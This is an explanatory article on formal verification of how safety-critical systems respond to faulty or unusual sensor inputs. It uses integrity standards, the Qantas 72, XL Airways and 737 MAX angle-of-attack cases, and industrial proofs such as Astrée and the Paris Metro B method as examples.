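# Formal verification of how safety-critical systems react to unusual sensor inputs

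## What is a safety-rated system, and what counts as an unexpected reaction to a sensor input?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people. Examples include flight controls, railway signalling, the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant and a car's automatic brakes. In most of these systems, sensors take measurements, a computer decides how to respond, and an actuator moves a valve, rudder or brake. Formal verification means trying to prove mathematically, usually with software that carries out most of the proof, that such a system stays within stated limits for every sensor input in a specified set, including unusual ones. Engineers have verified ordinary software this way for decades, but it is much harder when the computer relies on a camera and a trained neural network to perceive its surroundings.

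Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on a clear motorway when its forward sensors produce an unusual reading, and it brakes hard to a standstill for an obstacle that does not exist, which drivers call phantom braking. A second car is following 25 metres behind. Its driver takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard. In that second the second car covers 30 metres, five more than the gap, so it hits the first car, even though every brake pad, wire and chip in both cars may have worked perfectly.

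A limit on automatic braking must ensure that the car brakes when something is in its way and does not brake hard when nothing is. Safety is easier to ensure in many industrial systems because they can switch to a safe state, such as a closed valve or a stopped train, when an input is doubtful. A car in fast traffic cannot immediately reach such a state.

Bounded behaviour means that for every input in a declared set, the system's output or motion stays inside a declared safe set. In symbols, with f for the system, X for the input set and Y for the safe set:

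f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

For the braking car, an engineer might define X as every stream of distance readings that a clear road can produce, including streams in which one reading in ten is wild, and Y as every braking command below 2 m/s² (the numbers are only illustrative). Phantom braking can then happen either because the input was in X but the command fell outside Y, which means the system broke its bound, or because the input was outside X and the guarantee didn't cover it. The driver behind can't tell which happened, but the engineer would need to repair the system in the first case and widen X and produce a new proof in the second.

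### Integrity levels and what their numbers cover

A safety-rated system performs a safety function to a specified grade of reliability. The general standard for safety functions performed by electrical and electronic equipment, including computers, is IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Industries such as machinery, process plant and nuclear power have their own versions. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment "operating correctly in response to its inputs". A safety function combines an action, determined by a hazard analysis, with a grade, determined by a risk assessment. In IEC's example, the action is to open a valve within 2 seconds once the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The grade is a safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4 (the strictest),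 and it applies to the whole chain from sensor through computer to valve.

For functions that operate continuously or are needed often, such as a car's brakes, each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failures per hour. *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the bands below. The right-hand column converts them into years, using the slides' rounding of a year to 10,000 hours.

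| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 years |

A function that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, has a separate scale based on the probability that it fails when needed. For SIL 2, this probability is between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Critical functions in railway signalling often have to meet SIL 4.

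For cars, the standard ISO 26262 defines automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, with D the most demanding. Civil aviation has design assurance levels E to A, where A applies to functions whose failure could be catastrophic, meaning that it would prevent continued safe flight and landing. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains how the maximum acceptable rate of catastrophic failures is derived. Regulators want no such failure in the operational life of all aircraft of one type. That life amounts to some 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, so the rate must be no higher than about 10⁻⁹ per hour, the lower limit of the SIL 4 band.

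The table covers only some of the things that can go wrong. IEC 61508 separates random hardware failures, such as a worn relay, which come at unpredictable times as parts degrade, from systematic failures, which follow deterministically from some cause and disappear only when somebody changes the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedure. For example, a program with a wrong comparison fails every time the same inputs arrive in the same state, and only then. The distinction is not perfectly clean. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, called the definition of random failure incomplete and gave the example of stray photons that flip a bit in memory.

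The hourly figures apply to random hardware failures, not to software. IEC explained why in a 2005 text reproduced in Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity* (2025). Software does not wear out, and engineers do not widely accept that conventional reliability statistics apply to systematic behaviour, so safety integrity can generally be demonstrated numerically only for hardware. Assessors have to judge software qualitatively. "SIL 3 software" is shorthand for software developed using techniques suited to a SIL 3 function. Lundteigen and Rausand list techniques such as formal or semi-formal specification, modular design, restrictions on the programming language, fault detection, several kinds of testing, and formal verification.

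So a SIL 4 label on a train-control program records how carefully people built it, not a measured failure rate of less than once in a hundred million hours. Safety engineers argue about this, since the inputs that trigger a bug arrive more or less at random and a failure rate exists in principle, whether or not anyone can measure it. The draft third edition of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), separates the two ideas more than before by distinguishing the SIL that a function requires from the "systematic capability" that a component achieves, a grade without a failure rate behind it. It also clarifies how artificial intelligence falls within the standard's scope. The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects the new edition in early 2027; the second edition, of 2010, applies until then.

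### Four kinds of unusual input

Systematic faults matter here because unusual inputs expose them. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists particular combinations of inputs, and incorrect or incomplete sensor readings, among the triggers of failure in badly specified or badly designed systems. "Unusual" covers several situations that have little in common for the purposes of a proof.

A faulty sensor gives incorrect readings. If the true distance to the car ahead is 80 metres, a spike is a single reading of 4 metres between two correct ones. A freeze is a reading that stays at 80 while the true distance falls to 40. A bias is a constant error, such as 77 in place of 80 and 37 in place of 40. Freezes and biases are harder to catch than spikes because no single reading looks wrong. All three are easy to describe mathematically, so an engineer can specify in advance how large or how long a fault the system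 must withstand.

A rare but genuine scene is different because the sensor works correctly. The camera accurately records a stop sign half covered in snow, or a lorry lying on its side across two lanes, but the software may misinterpret the image. According to the National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), machine learning tends to do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. Whether a case is rare depends on the training data. An imaging system trained at a university hospital makes more errors at a veterans' hospital, because patients who were rare in the training data are common there.

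An attacker may also craft an input to mislead the system. Researchers have fooled vision systems in the physical world with stickers and similar modifications. On RobustBench, a standard benchmark for resistance to such attacks, the National Academies found that the best networks classified little more than 70 per cent of images correctly. Averages are of little use against an attacker, who looks for one bad input, even if it almost never occurs by chance.

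An input can also be unexpected because the specification doesn't allow for it. The National Academies use the term "open worlds" for settings in which new kinds of object keep turning up even inside the operational design domain, the declared conditions of place, weather, light and speed in which a system is meant to work. Whether an input counts as undeclared depends on the specification, not on the input's cause. A sensor bias of 3 metres is an ordinary fault covered by the proof if the specification allows for 5 metres, but it is an undeclared input outside the proof if the specification allows for only 1.

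### Dangerous behaviour with nothing broken

A phantom-braking incident can happen without any fault for an investigator to find. In their report, the National Academies give several reasons why a perception system can make errors while in perfect working order. The signal can be ambiguous, particularly for distant objects, in poor light or in fog. The training examples may have gaps or wrong labels. The system may also have learned to rely on a coincidence in the training data. For example, one classifier that told bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. The National Academies conclude that perception built with machine learning will never be perfect, and that designers of the surrounding system have to take that into account.

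ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on "safety of the intended functionality", deals with insufficiencies, where a component follows its design but the design is not good enough for the situation. ISO 26262 covers faults, where a component departs from its design. Replacing a component with another of the same design can fix a fault but not an insufficiency. For example, a new radar cures phantom braking caused by a failing amplifier, but if a network mistakes the shadow under a bridge for a lorry, a fresh copy of that network will make the same mistake at the same bridge.

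An ordinary software bug also remains after the swap, but an investigator can usually point to the line of code at fault and the requirement it violates. The network has no such line, and often nobody wrote a requirement about shadows under bridges. The error seems to fit IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure, since it has a deterministic cause and a change of design would remove it. But that classification doesn't seem very helpful, because the usual defences against systematic failure (careful specification, review, disciplined coding) all assume that somebody can say what the component should do in each case.

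### What a proof consists of

Verification requires a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property to prove. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) labels these S, E and Φ. The verifier checks whether S satisfies Φ in E and returns yes or no. A "no" normally comes with a counterexample, a concrete run that breaks the property. Some tools accompany a "yes" with a certificate that others can check.

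For the braking car, S is the braking program. E describes how the true distance can change and how the sensor can distort it. For example, E might say that each reading is within 2 metres of the true distance, except for one in ten, which may take any value. Φ could be that the braking command stays below 2 m/s² whenever the road is clear for 150 metres. E determines the input set, and E and Φ together form the specification.

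Engineers usually choose an environment model E that allows more than reality can produce. This is safe because a property that holds for a set of inputs also holds for any smaller set within it. However, it can produce spurious counterexamples, which are runs that violate the property in the model but could never happen on a road. Seshia and colleagues doubt that this approach works for a car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and where a model permissive enough to be safe would probably produce an overwhelming number of spurious counterexamples.

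A distance sensor with a 16-bit output has 65,536 possible readings, so ten readings in a row can form 2¹⁶⁰ sequences, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. That is too many to test individually, so testers run a sample and assume that similar sequences produce similar behaviour. A proof can cover every sequence at once. For example, if the last step of the program reduces every braking command above 9 m/s² to 9, no sequence can produce a command of 10. Testing alone is also impractical at the strictest integrity levels, where Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that it would require around a billion hours of operation.

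A test exercises the real sensor, wiring and timing, while a proof concerns a model. A proof about source code doesn't show what happens when a chip overheats. It also cannot find errors in the specification, which are fairly common. IEC's overview cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which the primary cause lay in the specification in 44 per cent of cases and in design and implementation in 15 per cent. The sample is small and comes from chemical plants and machinery, but Bloomfield and Rushby also count assumptions about the environment among the parts most prone to error. Writing a specification formally exposes some of these errors because it forces people to be precise.

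Three families of method do most of the proving. Seshia and colleagues note that chip designers use model checking and theorem proving routinely.

Model checking treats the system as a collection of states with permitted steps between them, and examines every state the system can reach. If a state violates the property being checked, the tool prints the path that leads to it.

In theorem proving, engineers write the system and the property as logical statements, then derive the property step by step. A computer checks each step and often finds many of them. The method works on systems with infinitely many states, but it takes a lot of skilled human labour.

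Abstract interpretation runs a program on whole ranges of values at once. If a reading lies between 0 and 200 and the program halves it and adds 5, the result lies between 5 and 105. The computed ranges may be wider than the true ones, so the method can raise false alarms. But it is sound, meaning it never proves a false property.

(Usage varies a little. Seshia and colleagues extend "formal verification" to simulations that hunt for violations of a formally stated property. In the stricter sense the term means proof, because a hunt that finds nothing leaves the question open.)

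### Neural networks, as far as verification needs them

From the standpoint of a proof, a neural network is a long piece of arithmetic arranged in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another. The first list is the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and the last is the answer, such as one score for "obstacle" and one for "clear road". Every number in between comes from a neuron, which multiplies each number of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the "bias", no relation to a sensor's bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. In verification work this is mostly the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

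ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU turns negative sums into zero and passes positive ones unchanged. For example, a neuron might have two inputs, a scaled distance of 0.8 and a scaled closing speed of 0.5, with weights −2 and 3 and a constant of 0.4. The sum is −1.6 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 0.3, so the output is 0.3. If the distance increases to 1.0, the sum becomes −0.1 and the output is 0. The neuron responds to obstacles that are near and closing fast. Its output is linear on either side of the point where the sum is zero, so the output of a whole network of such neurons is made up of flat pieces, possibly a very large number of them. Without the ReLU, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum and could represent little of interest.

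Engineers start with random weights rather than choosing them by hand. They then run labelled examples through the network, measure the error as a single number, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat these steps many thousands or millions of times. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the result as millions or even billions of individually adjusted weights, and the hope that a network that works on its training examples will work on all similar ones.

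Once training stops and the weights are fixed, the model S is in one sense known more exactly than most software, because every weight is known to the last digit. If the network keeps learning in service, S changes and any earlier proof no longer applies. The property Φ is harder to specify. The National Academies observe that the data specify what a trained component should do, and that specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every combination of camera image and laser range readings.

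## How is a reaction to faulty sensor data bounded in conventional software?

A conventional flight control computer is easier to specify than a trained network because its inputs are a limited list of numbers with known physical meanings. Engineers specify what the program must do with each one before coding begins. Even so, bad data from a single unit once caused an airliner to pitch down violently while its software was following the specification exactly.

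The aircraft was an Airbus A330, Qantas flight 72, flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 with 315 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011), traces the event to a rare fault in one air data unit combined with a gap in the algorithm that should have filtered out such faults.

### What the air data unit sent

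The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The A330's flight control computers therefore push the nose down when the angle gets too large. They receive the angle from three identical air data units, each with its own sensor on the fuselage.

While the aircraft cruised at 37,000 feet, unit 1 began to output intermittent wrong values. The recorder, which stored one sample per second, showed the first angle-of-attack spike as successive values of 2.1°, 50.625° and 2.1°. The sensor was working correctly, but the unit's processor had probably been labelling the value of one quantity as another, so it sent an unrelated number as the angle of attack. The unit flagged most of its faulty inertial data, such as attitude and heading, as invalid, but it sent the air data spikes as valid. The ATSB never found what triggered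 the fault, and knew of only three cases in 128 million hours of operation.

The autopilot disconnected within seconds, and the crew heard stall and overspeed warnings, although the aircraft was close to neither condition. Two minutes after the first bad data, the computers moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, 10° nose-down. The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon and the vertical acceleration reached −0.80 g, enough to throw people without seat belts against the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet before returning to its previous altitude. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

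At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts undone.

### How the computers filtered the angle of attack

The software had four rules for turning three readings into the one value it used. In simplified form:

1. Normally, take the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limit how fast this average may change.
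2. Every 40 milliseconds, compare the readings with the median, the middle one of the three. If sensor 1 or 2 strays from it by more than a threshold, ignore both and use the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a sensor stays beyond the threshold for more than one second, discard its unit for the rest of the flight and work with the other two.
4. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, if no unit has gone, take the current average of sensors 1 and 2 for one cycle, with no comparison and no rate limit. Then return to rule 1.

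These rules handle most faults. If a reading jumps and stays wrong, the software excludes that unit after one second, before the hold ends. A single spike is over long before the software checks the reading again, and further spikes during the hold have no effect. The rules fail when the first spike lasts less than one second and a second spike is present 1.2 seconds after the first began, because rule 4 then accepts the second spike.

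On the Qantas flight, the average of 50.6° and 2.3° was about 26°. Two functions reacted to it, one adding 4° of elevator and the other 6°. Airbus reproduced the recorded elevator movement in simulation by letting the second spike last about 400 milliseconds past the end of the hold. The rate limit, which is meant to stop sudden jumps, then prolonged the error. Because the false value had already entered, the limit let it fall only gradually, and the nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds.

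A larger spike would have done less harm. When the average exceeds 30°, the computers switch to a simpler mode without the first of the two functions. A 60° spike would have averaged to about 31°, triggering this switch and leaving only 6° of elevator movement. A tester who tried only the most extreme inputs would therefore have missed the worst case.

Redundancy didn't help much either. Each flight control computer has two channels that check each other. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but they worked from the same specification, so both channels had the same gap. The channels disagreed briefly because they sampled the data at slightly different moments. This disagreement passed control to another computer, which ran the same algorithm.

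### An assumption about one faulty unit

The first version of the algorithm, taken from the smaller A320, had no hold. During a test flight of an A340 (the A330's four-engined counterpart) in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong together, and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was right. In response, Airbus redesigned the algorithm and added the hold. Its engineers judged that an aircraft could safely fly on an old value for at most 1.2 seconds during a manoeuvre. To guard against stale data, they therefore included rule 4, which prevents a second hold from starting until the software has taken in a new reading.

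The written requirement was that the aircraft must behave acceptably if one of the three values drifted steadily off. Airbus told the investigators that it had also considered spikes and had concluded that the algorithm could withstand any failure of a single unit. The ATSB found no evidence that anyone had formally stated this assumption in the specification or the safety assessment. The assessment did list the dangerous outcome, a pitch-down that the crew cannot counteract, but the only cause it identified was two units sending wrong data at the same time, with a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but only a very few on any one flight, and the maker of the air data unit had not listed repeated spikes as a possible failure.

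One such event in 28 million flight hours is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, though an estimate from a single event is very uncertain. This rate satisfied the regulations, which class an effect of this severity as "hazardous", one grade below catastrophic, and allow 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per hour. It was about 36 times Airbus's stricter objective of 10⁻⁹.

Airbus had used formal methods in the sense that its engineers wrote the requirements in a graphical language with exactly defined symbols and generated much of the code automatically. This reduces errors in translating requirements into code, but it can't remove errors in the requirements themselves. The ATSB describes wide agreement that most software problems behind accidents are requirements errors. Simulation and flight tests had little chance of finding the gap, because nobody would have tried two spikes 1.2 seconds apart unless they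 already suspected that pattern could cause a problem.

The investigators thought that systematically examining all types of input in every mode of the algorithm, and especially at the transitions between modes, would probably have found it. They were more doubtful about the automated safety analysis of the time, which fed known kinds of equipment failure into a model of the system and had mostly dealt with simple, permanent faults. That doubt seems right for tools that depend on a catalogue of failures. It applies less to model checking the filter by itself, because the engineer can let the faulty input take any value at every cycle, and the tool finds the harmful pattern even if nobody has thought of it.

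### A simplified filter and its proof

A simplified teaching model of the filter, which is not Airbus's actual algorithm, shows how much depends on the input assumption. The model has one sensor and detects every spike in normal operation.

Let a(k) be the true angle at cycle k, x(k) the reading and y(k) the output. A reading is good if it lies within e of the truth, and any other reading is a spike. The true angle changes by at most d per cycle. The first reading is good. The filter works as follows:

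- In normal operation it passes on a good reading, so y(k) = x(k).
- If x(k) is a spike, it outputs the last good value for N cycles, from k to k + N − 1.
- At cycle k + N it outputs x(k + N), whatever that is, and returns to normal operation.

Now assume at most one spike per hold period, meaning that the N readings after any spike are all good. Then the error always satisfies

|y(k) − a(k)| ≤ e + N·d

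The proof covers the only three ways an output can arise. A good reading passed on in normal operation is within e of the truth. A held value was within e when the filter stored it, and the truth has since moved by at most d in each of at most N cycles, so the held value is within e + N·d. The reading that the filter accepts unchecked at the end of a hold comes N cycles after a spike, so by the assumption it is good and within e. With 40-millisecond cycles, a hold of N = 30 cycles lasts 1.2 seconds. If e is 0.2° and d is 0.05°, the output is never more than 0.2 + 30 × 0.05 = 1.7° from the truth.

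Suppose instead that the sensor may send anything at any time. A model checker would now return a counterexample such as this one:

| Cycle | True angle | Reading | Output | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2° | 2° | 2° | passes the reading on |
| 1 | 2° | 50° | 2° | detects a spike, starts the hold |
| 2 to 30 | 2° | 2° | 2° | holds |
| 31 | 2° | 50° | 50° | accepts the reading unchecked |

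The error at cycle 31 is 48°, compared with a proved bound of 1.7°. Both verdicts are correct, because the program is the same but the assumption about its input has changed. Random testing would be slow to find this error, because if a tester adds one more single-cycle spike in the 30 cycles after the first, only one of the 30 possible positions causes harm.

Checking the reading at the end of the hold, and holding again if it is bad, removes this counterexample. But then a sensor that keeps sending bad readings can make the filter hold one value indefinitely, and the bound grows with every extra hold. No program can avoid this problem if it relies on a single sensor that may send anything. If the true angle is 2° in one flight and 12° in another, a faulty sensor could send the same readings in both. Any program that receives only those readings must give the same output both times, so it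 is wrong by 5° or more in at least one of the flights.

### The median of three sensors

With three sensors, the bound becomes provable again if the software uses the median of the readings and at least two of them lie within e of the true angle a. The third can have any value.

If the median were greater than a + e, the largest reading would be too, so two readings would lie above a + e. This is impossible because at most one reading may lie outside the range from a − e to a + e. The same argument rules out a median below a − e. The median is therefore within e of the true value.

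The median of the readings 2.0, 2.1 and 50.0 is 2.1, while their mean is 18.0. The proof covers a single moment and the filter keeps no memory, so the bound holds regardless of when spikes arrive or how many there are. With the numbers above, the bound is also tighter than before, at 0.2° instead of 1.7°.

This is a standard technique, and the A330 used the median for most of its air data. It did not use the median for the angle of attack because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors can be off in the same direction even though neither is faulty. Suppose the left sensor correctly reads 2.0° and the right ones read 5.0° and 5.1°. The median is 5.0°, which is 3° too high, whereas the average of sensors 1 and 2 is 3.5°. An engineer could keep the median and set e to 3°,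 and the proof would still hold, but with a much looser bound.

After the accident, Airbus kept using the average of sensors 1 and 2 but removed the hold. It also added more comparisons of the three values and a check that monitors each sensor for oscillation. If the check detects a problem, it discards the unit for the rest of the flight.

### Two sensors that fail alike

The median proof requires two good readings out of three. On 27 November 2008, seven weeks after the Qantas flight, an Airbus A320 of XL Airways Germany had only one good reading. Flight 888T was a check of the aircraft's systems at the end of a lease. According to the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet. AIN's *A320 accident crew did not notice jammed AOA probes* (2010) reports that both sensors had taken in water when maintenance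 technicians rinsed the aircraft without proper protection. The water froze at altitude.

One frozen reading is hard to notice, and two frozen at similar values appear to confirm each other. Suppose both are stuck at 3° while the aircraft slows down and the true angle rises to 15°, which sensor 3 reports correctly (the figures are invented). The median of 3, 3 and 15 is 3, so the vote rejects the only working sensor. The theorem about the median is still true, but its condition is not met here.

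According to the online summary *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, the blocked sensors left the aircraft without its normal angle-of-attack protection. As the crew kept reducing speed in a low-speed test, the computers did not push the nose down when they should have, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Mediterranean, killing all seven people on board. The A330's computers had made the opposite error, pushing the nose down when nothing was wrong.

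Factors other than the vote also contributed. The Flight Safety Foundation, summarising the BEA's final report, says that the crew carried out the low-speed checks at a relatively low altitude and lacked training and experience in such flights. AIN adds that they were improvising procedures, which raised their workload.

Airbus had foreseen that two angle-of-attack sources could be wrong at once, for both the A320's algorithm and the A330's, and had calculated that this was extremely improbable on the A330. Such calculations can be badly wrong when failures share a cause. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently, both fail within the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But one careless rinse can disable both, and a fourth sensor of the same kind, rinsed in the same way, might have frozen too. Comparison with a different kind of measurement is more promising. In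 discussing the Qantas flight, the ATSB mentions checking the angle of attack against the aircraft's pitch, which comes from instruments inside the fuselage.

### When the requirement is wrong

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used only one on any given flight. MCAS adjusted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the active sensor read about 21° too high. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the reading jumped to about 75°. On both flights, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The crashes killed 346 people.

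Verifying the code against its requirements would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in the choice of inputs, which was made before the code was written. The requirement was, in essence, that a high reading from the active sensor should lead to a nose-down command, and the code met it. The argument about two flights with identical readings applies here, so no program that reads a single sensor can bound its reaction to an arbitrary fault in that sensor.

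Boeing's revised version compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5° or more with the flaps up. The comparison can show that one sensor is wrong, but not which one. That is enough for a function the aircraft can do without, such as MCAS, but not for one that has to keep working. Boeing also limited MCAS to a single activation each time the angle of attack becomes high, and to a force that a pilot can overcome by pulling on the control column. Limiting the output is useful because it doesn't depend on any assumption about the sensors.

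### What industrial proof has achieved

Engineers have proved properties of much larger programs than these filters. Astrée, a tool developed at the École normale supérieure in Paris, uses abstract interpretation, calculating with whole ranges of values, to prove that a C program has no run-time errors, such as division by zero, numerical overflow or access outside an array. Its developers reported that in 2003 it proved this for the 132,000-line primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 in 80 minutes on an ordinary computer, with no false alarms.

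Control software contains many digital filters that feed earlier outputs back into later ones. If the analyzer tracks each value as a simple range, its bounds on such a filter can grow at every cycle and cause false alarms, even though the real values stay small. To get to zero false alarms, Astrée's developers added shapes that fit the values more closely, including ellipses that enclose each pair of successive filter values.

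The ATSB says that the gap in the angle-of-attack algorithm had existed on the A330 and A340 since they entered service, so the software that Astrée checked in 2003 very probably contained it. The gap is consistent with Astrée's proof, which showed that the program would not crash or compute nonsense for inputs in their declared ranges. A spike of 50.625° was an allowed value, and averaging 50.6 and 2.3 to get 26 is correct arithmetic that causes no overflow. Whether the aircraft should then lower its nose is a separate property that somebody would have had to specify.

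The B method, devised by the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial, goes further by proving that a program meets its specification. Engineers begin with an abstract model and its invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, such as that two trains never occupy the same section of track. They then refine the model in steps until it is detailed enough to translate into ordinary code. At each step, a software tool generates proof obligations, small theorems that, once proved, together show that the more detailed version still conforms to the more abstract one.

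The standard example is Paris Metro line 14, a driverless line that opened in 1998. Its safety-critical software came from about 115,000 lines of B, which were translated into 86,000 lines of Ada, with some 27,800 proof obligations. Software proved more than 90% of these automatically, and people guided the remaining proofs, which took around seven person-months. The developers reported that later testing and the first years of service found no bugs in the proved software. These figures come from the developers, but the line ran for years on the first version of its safety software, which is respectable evidence.

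A metro is a favourable setting, though, because trains move along one dimension, the operator controls the track, and a train that receives a doubtful input can brake. The proofs also assume that the trains' measurements of position and speed stay within stated errors, and that the processor executes the program as written. To detect execution errors, the computer on line 14 stores each safety-related value with a check code and updates both in every calculation. If a value is corrupted, it no longer matches its code and the system falls back to a safe state.

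A recent A320 case concerns this second assumption. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots, and several people on board needed hospital treatment. Four weeks later Airbus asked operators of about 6,000 A320-family aircraft to change the software or hardware of a flight control computer before further flights. For most of the aircraft, this meant reinstalling an earlier version of the software. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The corruption arises inside the computer, after the sensors have delivered correct readings, so taking the median of three sensors does not protect against it. The ATSB had already described this hazard in 2011, when it considered whether a high-energy particle had upset the air data unit on the Qantas flight and found too little evidence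 to decide.

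## Where do safety standards call for formal methods, and what do they say of learned components?

Safety standards for civil systems either recommend formal methods, more strongly as the integrity level rises, or let a manufacturer submit a proof in place of certain tests. No international standard required the developers of Paris Metro line 14 to prove their software correct, and none would today. The standards give much less guidance on trained networks, and the best-known entry on artificial intelligence advises against using it above the lowest integrity level.

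The standards are voluntary, and IEC describes its own publications as recommendations for international use. They become binding only when a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires compliance. Such requirements are normal in aviation and on the railways, so the exact grade a standard gives a technique matters a good deal.

### Recommended, required or accepted for credit

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, has tables that grade techniques for each phase of development at each SIL. The grades are "highly recommended", "recommended", "not recommended" and a dash, which means no recommendation either way. Formal methods for specifying requirements get a dash at SIL 1, are "recommended" at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and are "highly recommended" at SIL 4. Formal proof has the same grades in the table on verification.

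Developers can leave out a highly recommended technique. Omron, describing the equivalent tables for hardware, explains that they must give written reasons for doing so, or for using a technique graded "not recommended". The tables also treat some techniques as alternatives. Formal methods for requirements share a row with semi-formal methods, such as state diagrams, which are also highly recommended at SIL 4, the strictest level, so a developer can satisfy that row without using formal methods.

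Formal methods are not mandatory for SIL 4 software partly because of lobbying, according to *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020), which reports that major European companies repeatedly blocked attempts to require them. For a time, the British Ministry of Defence's standard Def Stan 00-55 did require suppliers to specify and verify safety-critical software formally. The full 1997 version kept this requirement, but a later issue recommended civil standards such as IEC 61508 instead.

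Strict requirements have lasted longer in computer security. The highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, requires developers to formally verify the low-level design with mathematical models and theorem proving, according to *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (2017).

The main safety standards for conventional software compare as follows.

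| Standard | Field | Position on formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3 | General | Recommended at SIL 2 and 3, highly recommended at SIL 4 |
| EN 50128 | Railways | Highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4 |
| ISO 26262-6 | Cars | Formal verification recommended at ASIL C and D |
| DO-178C with DO-333 | Civil aviation | Accepted for credit in place of some tests |

The railway standard is the most favourable to proof, which *Software is infrastructure* (2025) attributes to the success of projects such as those using the B method. One signalling system developed with B now runs on more than 100 metro lines. The same paper cites a European cost-benefit analysis that projected savings of about five times the cost of using formal methods, though a projection is weaker evidence than a finished project's accounts. In B projects, proof replaces most testing of individual software modules, but engineers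 still test the complete system.

EN 50716, published in November 2023, replaces both EN 50128 and the separate standard for software on board trains. The Slovak standards office has set 30 October 2026 as the date for withdrawing its national editions of the two older standards (ÚNMS SR, *Railway Applications*, 2024). Ansys, which sells a formal modelling tool, says that EN 50716 places more emphasis on formal methods at SIL 1 and SIL 2. The new standard also has a "mandatory" grade above "highly recommended". Verifysoft's *EN 50716 Railway Applications* says this grade applies to coding standards, the rules on how programmers may use a language, at SIL 3 and SIL 4.

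Carmakers are under less pressure to use formal verification. *Formal Methods* (2020), a guide to industrial practice, notes that ISO 26262 does not strictly enforce it, although some suppliers verify parts of their software anyway. The standard only "recommends" formal verification even at ASIL D, the strictest level, but highly recommends testing against the requirements at every level, so a proof adds to the tests instead of replacing them. ISO 26262 does require a safety case, and a proof can be part of the evidence for it. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) describes a safety case as an argument that the safety requirements are complete and that the evidence satisfies them.

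In aviation, DO-178C sets objectives that applicants must meet at each design assurance level, and its supplement DO-333 explains how formal analysis can meet some of them. Applicants receive "credit" for a proof when the certification authority accepts it as fulfilling an objective that would otherwise need tests. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) gives the example of unit proof in place of unit testing. For a function that caps braking commands at 9 m/s², a unit test tries chosen values, perhaps −1, 5, 9 and 12, while a unit proof covers every value the function can receive.

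*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that a formal method must be sound to receive this credit. A result about the source code also does not automatically count for the compiled program, because the compiler may introduce errors. The manufacturer must show that compilation preserves the property and must still run tests on the real flight computer. Avionics developers have used the tool Frama-C for unit proofs of individual C functions in some parts of their software.

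### What the recommendation leaves open

IEC 61508 lists "formal methods" as a single row in a table, although Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, counted hundreds of them. He objected that the standard recommends techniques without requiring developers to demonstrate any property of the finished software. He knew of no reliable data linking formal methods alone to very low failure rates. The British company Praxis had achieved up to a hundred times fewer errors than the usual one to three per thousand lines of code, but Ladkin thought that a company's culture and the continuity of its staff also affected such figures.

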